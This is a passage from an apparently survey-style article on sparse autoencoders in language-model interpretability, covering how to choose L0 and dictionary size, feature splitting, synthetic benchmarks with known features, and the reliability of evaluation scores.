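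Across five seeds in the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder was too small, with 25 latents for 50 features, the minimum was near 7.6. This was roughly as expected, since 7.6 is the L0 of the 25 most common features, although some mixing remained. A smaller dictionary therefore needs a lower L0.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. To check this value, they used sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept in text. Scores averaged over more than 100 tasks peaked at about the same L0.

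Most of the autoencoders in two public collections have an L0 below 100, including those for large models. At 7 bits per value, an L0 of 50 with 32,768 latents allows at most 1,100 bits per token, compared with 4,400 for an L0 of 200. If the indicator is right, many published latents are mixtures, which may help explain why steering a model by turning up a single latent often gives disappointing results.

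The indicator is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. The method also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular, so if related features have similar directions in a real model, the minimum could be at the wrong L0. The best L0 may differ between latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more features.

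Attempts to set L0 automatically have had mixed results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a procedure that starts with a high L0 and lowers it during training until the similarity stops falling. It worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones. JumpReLU autoencoders stayed near the correct L0 in the toy model over a wide range of penalties. Another design, Top-AFA, adds latents for each input until their combined size is close to the input's. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), its L0 was about 1,184, while the researchers had set most of the other autoencoders to about 380.

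### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues choose L0 and the dictionary size together by looking for the shortest description of the activations.

1. Fix the largest acceptable error.
2. Train autoencoders with various sizes and L0 values that all meet it.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the error allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values and add them up.
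5. Keep the autoencoder with the smallest total.

The researchers tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with about 5 bits per value. Small dictionaries with a high L0 learned fragments of digits, and large ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. An intermediate dictionary size and L0 gave the shortest description, with latents that resembled pen strokes shared by several digits. The result is sensible, but MNIST has no list of true strokes to check the latents against, and they did not run the procedure on a language model.

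Description length also guards against an extreme dictionary with one latent for every possible text, where each latent acts like a serial number. For GPT-2 and texts of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues report a description length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, but this is still more than the 1,405 bits for the ordinary autoencoder.

Minimising L0 alone can favour needless latents. Suppose features A and B each appear in 10% of tokens. A code can use two latents, or three that separately represent "A only", "B only" and "both". By the entropy formula, the costs per token are:

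| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-latent code always has a lower L0, but it takes fewer bits only if the features often appear together.

As with most of the rules based on the reconstruction curve, someone still has to choose an acceptable error for the procedure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that it cannot choose L0 for a fixed dictionary size, because it compares only autoencoders with nearly equal errors.

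### Features that split

As dictionaries grow, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and measured how the error changed when latents from larger autoencoders were added to smaller ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such latents usually lowered the error, so the smaller autoencoder was missing information. Each doubling in size also lowered the error by 6% to 18%, so the curve has no obvious stopping point. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable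 Features in Language Models* (2023) had reported a similarly smooth curve when varying sparsity, and took it as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

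Leask and colleagues argue that training for sparsity favours latents that represent combinations of features, because fewer latents are then active at once. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and that researchers should pick a size to suit the task.

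Peng and colleagues dispute this. Their theory predicts that a larger autoencoder with a suitable L0 keeps the most common features and adds rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latent directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger autoencoder.

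They also saw a feature split and then return. With 512 latents, the latent for inputs beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it was active on only 24%, because a separate latent now represented "ab". At much larger sizes, a latent for "a" in general reappeared. When they set the L0 of the smaller autoencoders to 128, the same as the largest, the drop at the middle sizes disappeared.

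Much of the splitting may therefore come from too low an L0. The GPT-2 autoencoders in Leask and colleagues' study all had an L0 between 35 and 44, so the Einstein result might change at a higher L0, but no one seems to have tested this on GPT-2. The other 30% of Peng and colleagues' small-dictionary latents had no match in at least one larger autoencoder. As with image models, latents that recur can still be wrong.

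### Tests with known features

Two groups tested larger artificial data in 2026. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, with correlations, families of related features and a true L0 of 34. They trained five kinds of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45. Each had 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

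None of the autoencoders recovered the features well at any L0. F1 combines how often the feature is present when a latent is active with how many of the feature's appearances the latent detects. A classifier trained with labels reached an F1 of 0.97, while the best autoencoder, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached 0.88. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct the activations from only its first latents, so it tends to put common features there. This one reconstructed the activations poorly. Raising L0 made the latents detect more of the features' appearances, but also made them activate more often when the features were absent.

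In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) matched the autoencoders' settings to the data. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with 20 active on average, and the autoencoders had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although these three autoencoders each explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

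This test is hard because the data had only about as many dimensions as recovery requires. The compressed-sensing formula gives about 100 dimensions, up to a constant, for 20 active features out of 3,200, and the data had 100. By the same formula, *SynthSAEBench* needs about 210 dimensions and has 768. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that recovery was possible, so the correct L0 is not always enough, depending on the kind of autoencoder.

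### No list of features to check against

The factors in dSprites are known because a program generated the images from a list of them. A language model's activations come from training, so no such list exists, and even the number of features is unknown. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. For example, the latents for days of the week in one GPT-2 autoencoder trace out a circle. A person can give a latent a sensible label by reading the texts that activate it, but this does not show that the model uses that concept as a unit.

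Researchers therefore rely on indirect scores, and autoencoders can score well without learning much. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B with some parts frozen at random values. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

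*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six scores from a standard test suite. Two got worse as autoencoders trained for longer. The most reliable was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, based on the same benchmark that supported the L0 of about 200. Even this score had trouble separating variants of one design. It can probably distinguish an L0 of 20 from one of 200, but not 200 from 250.

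In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months.
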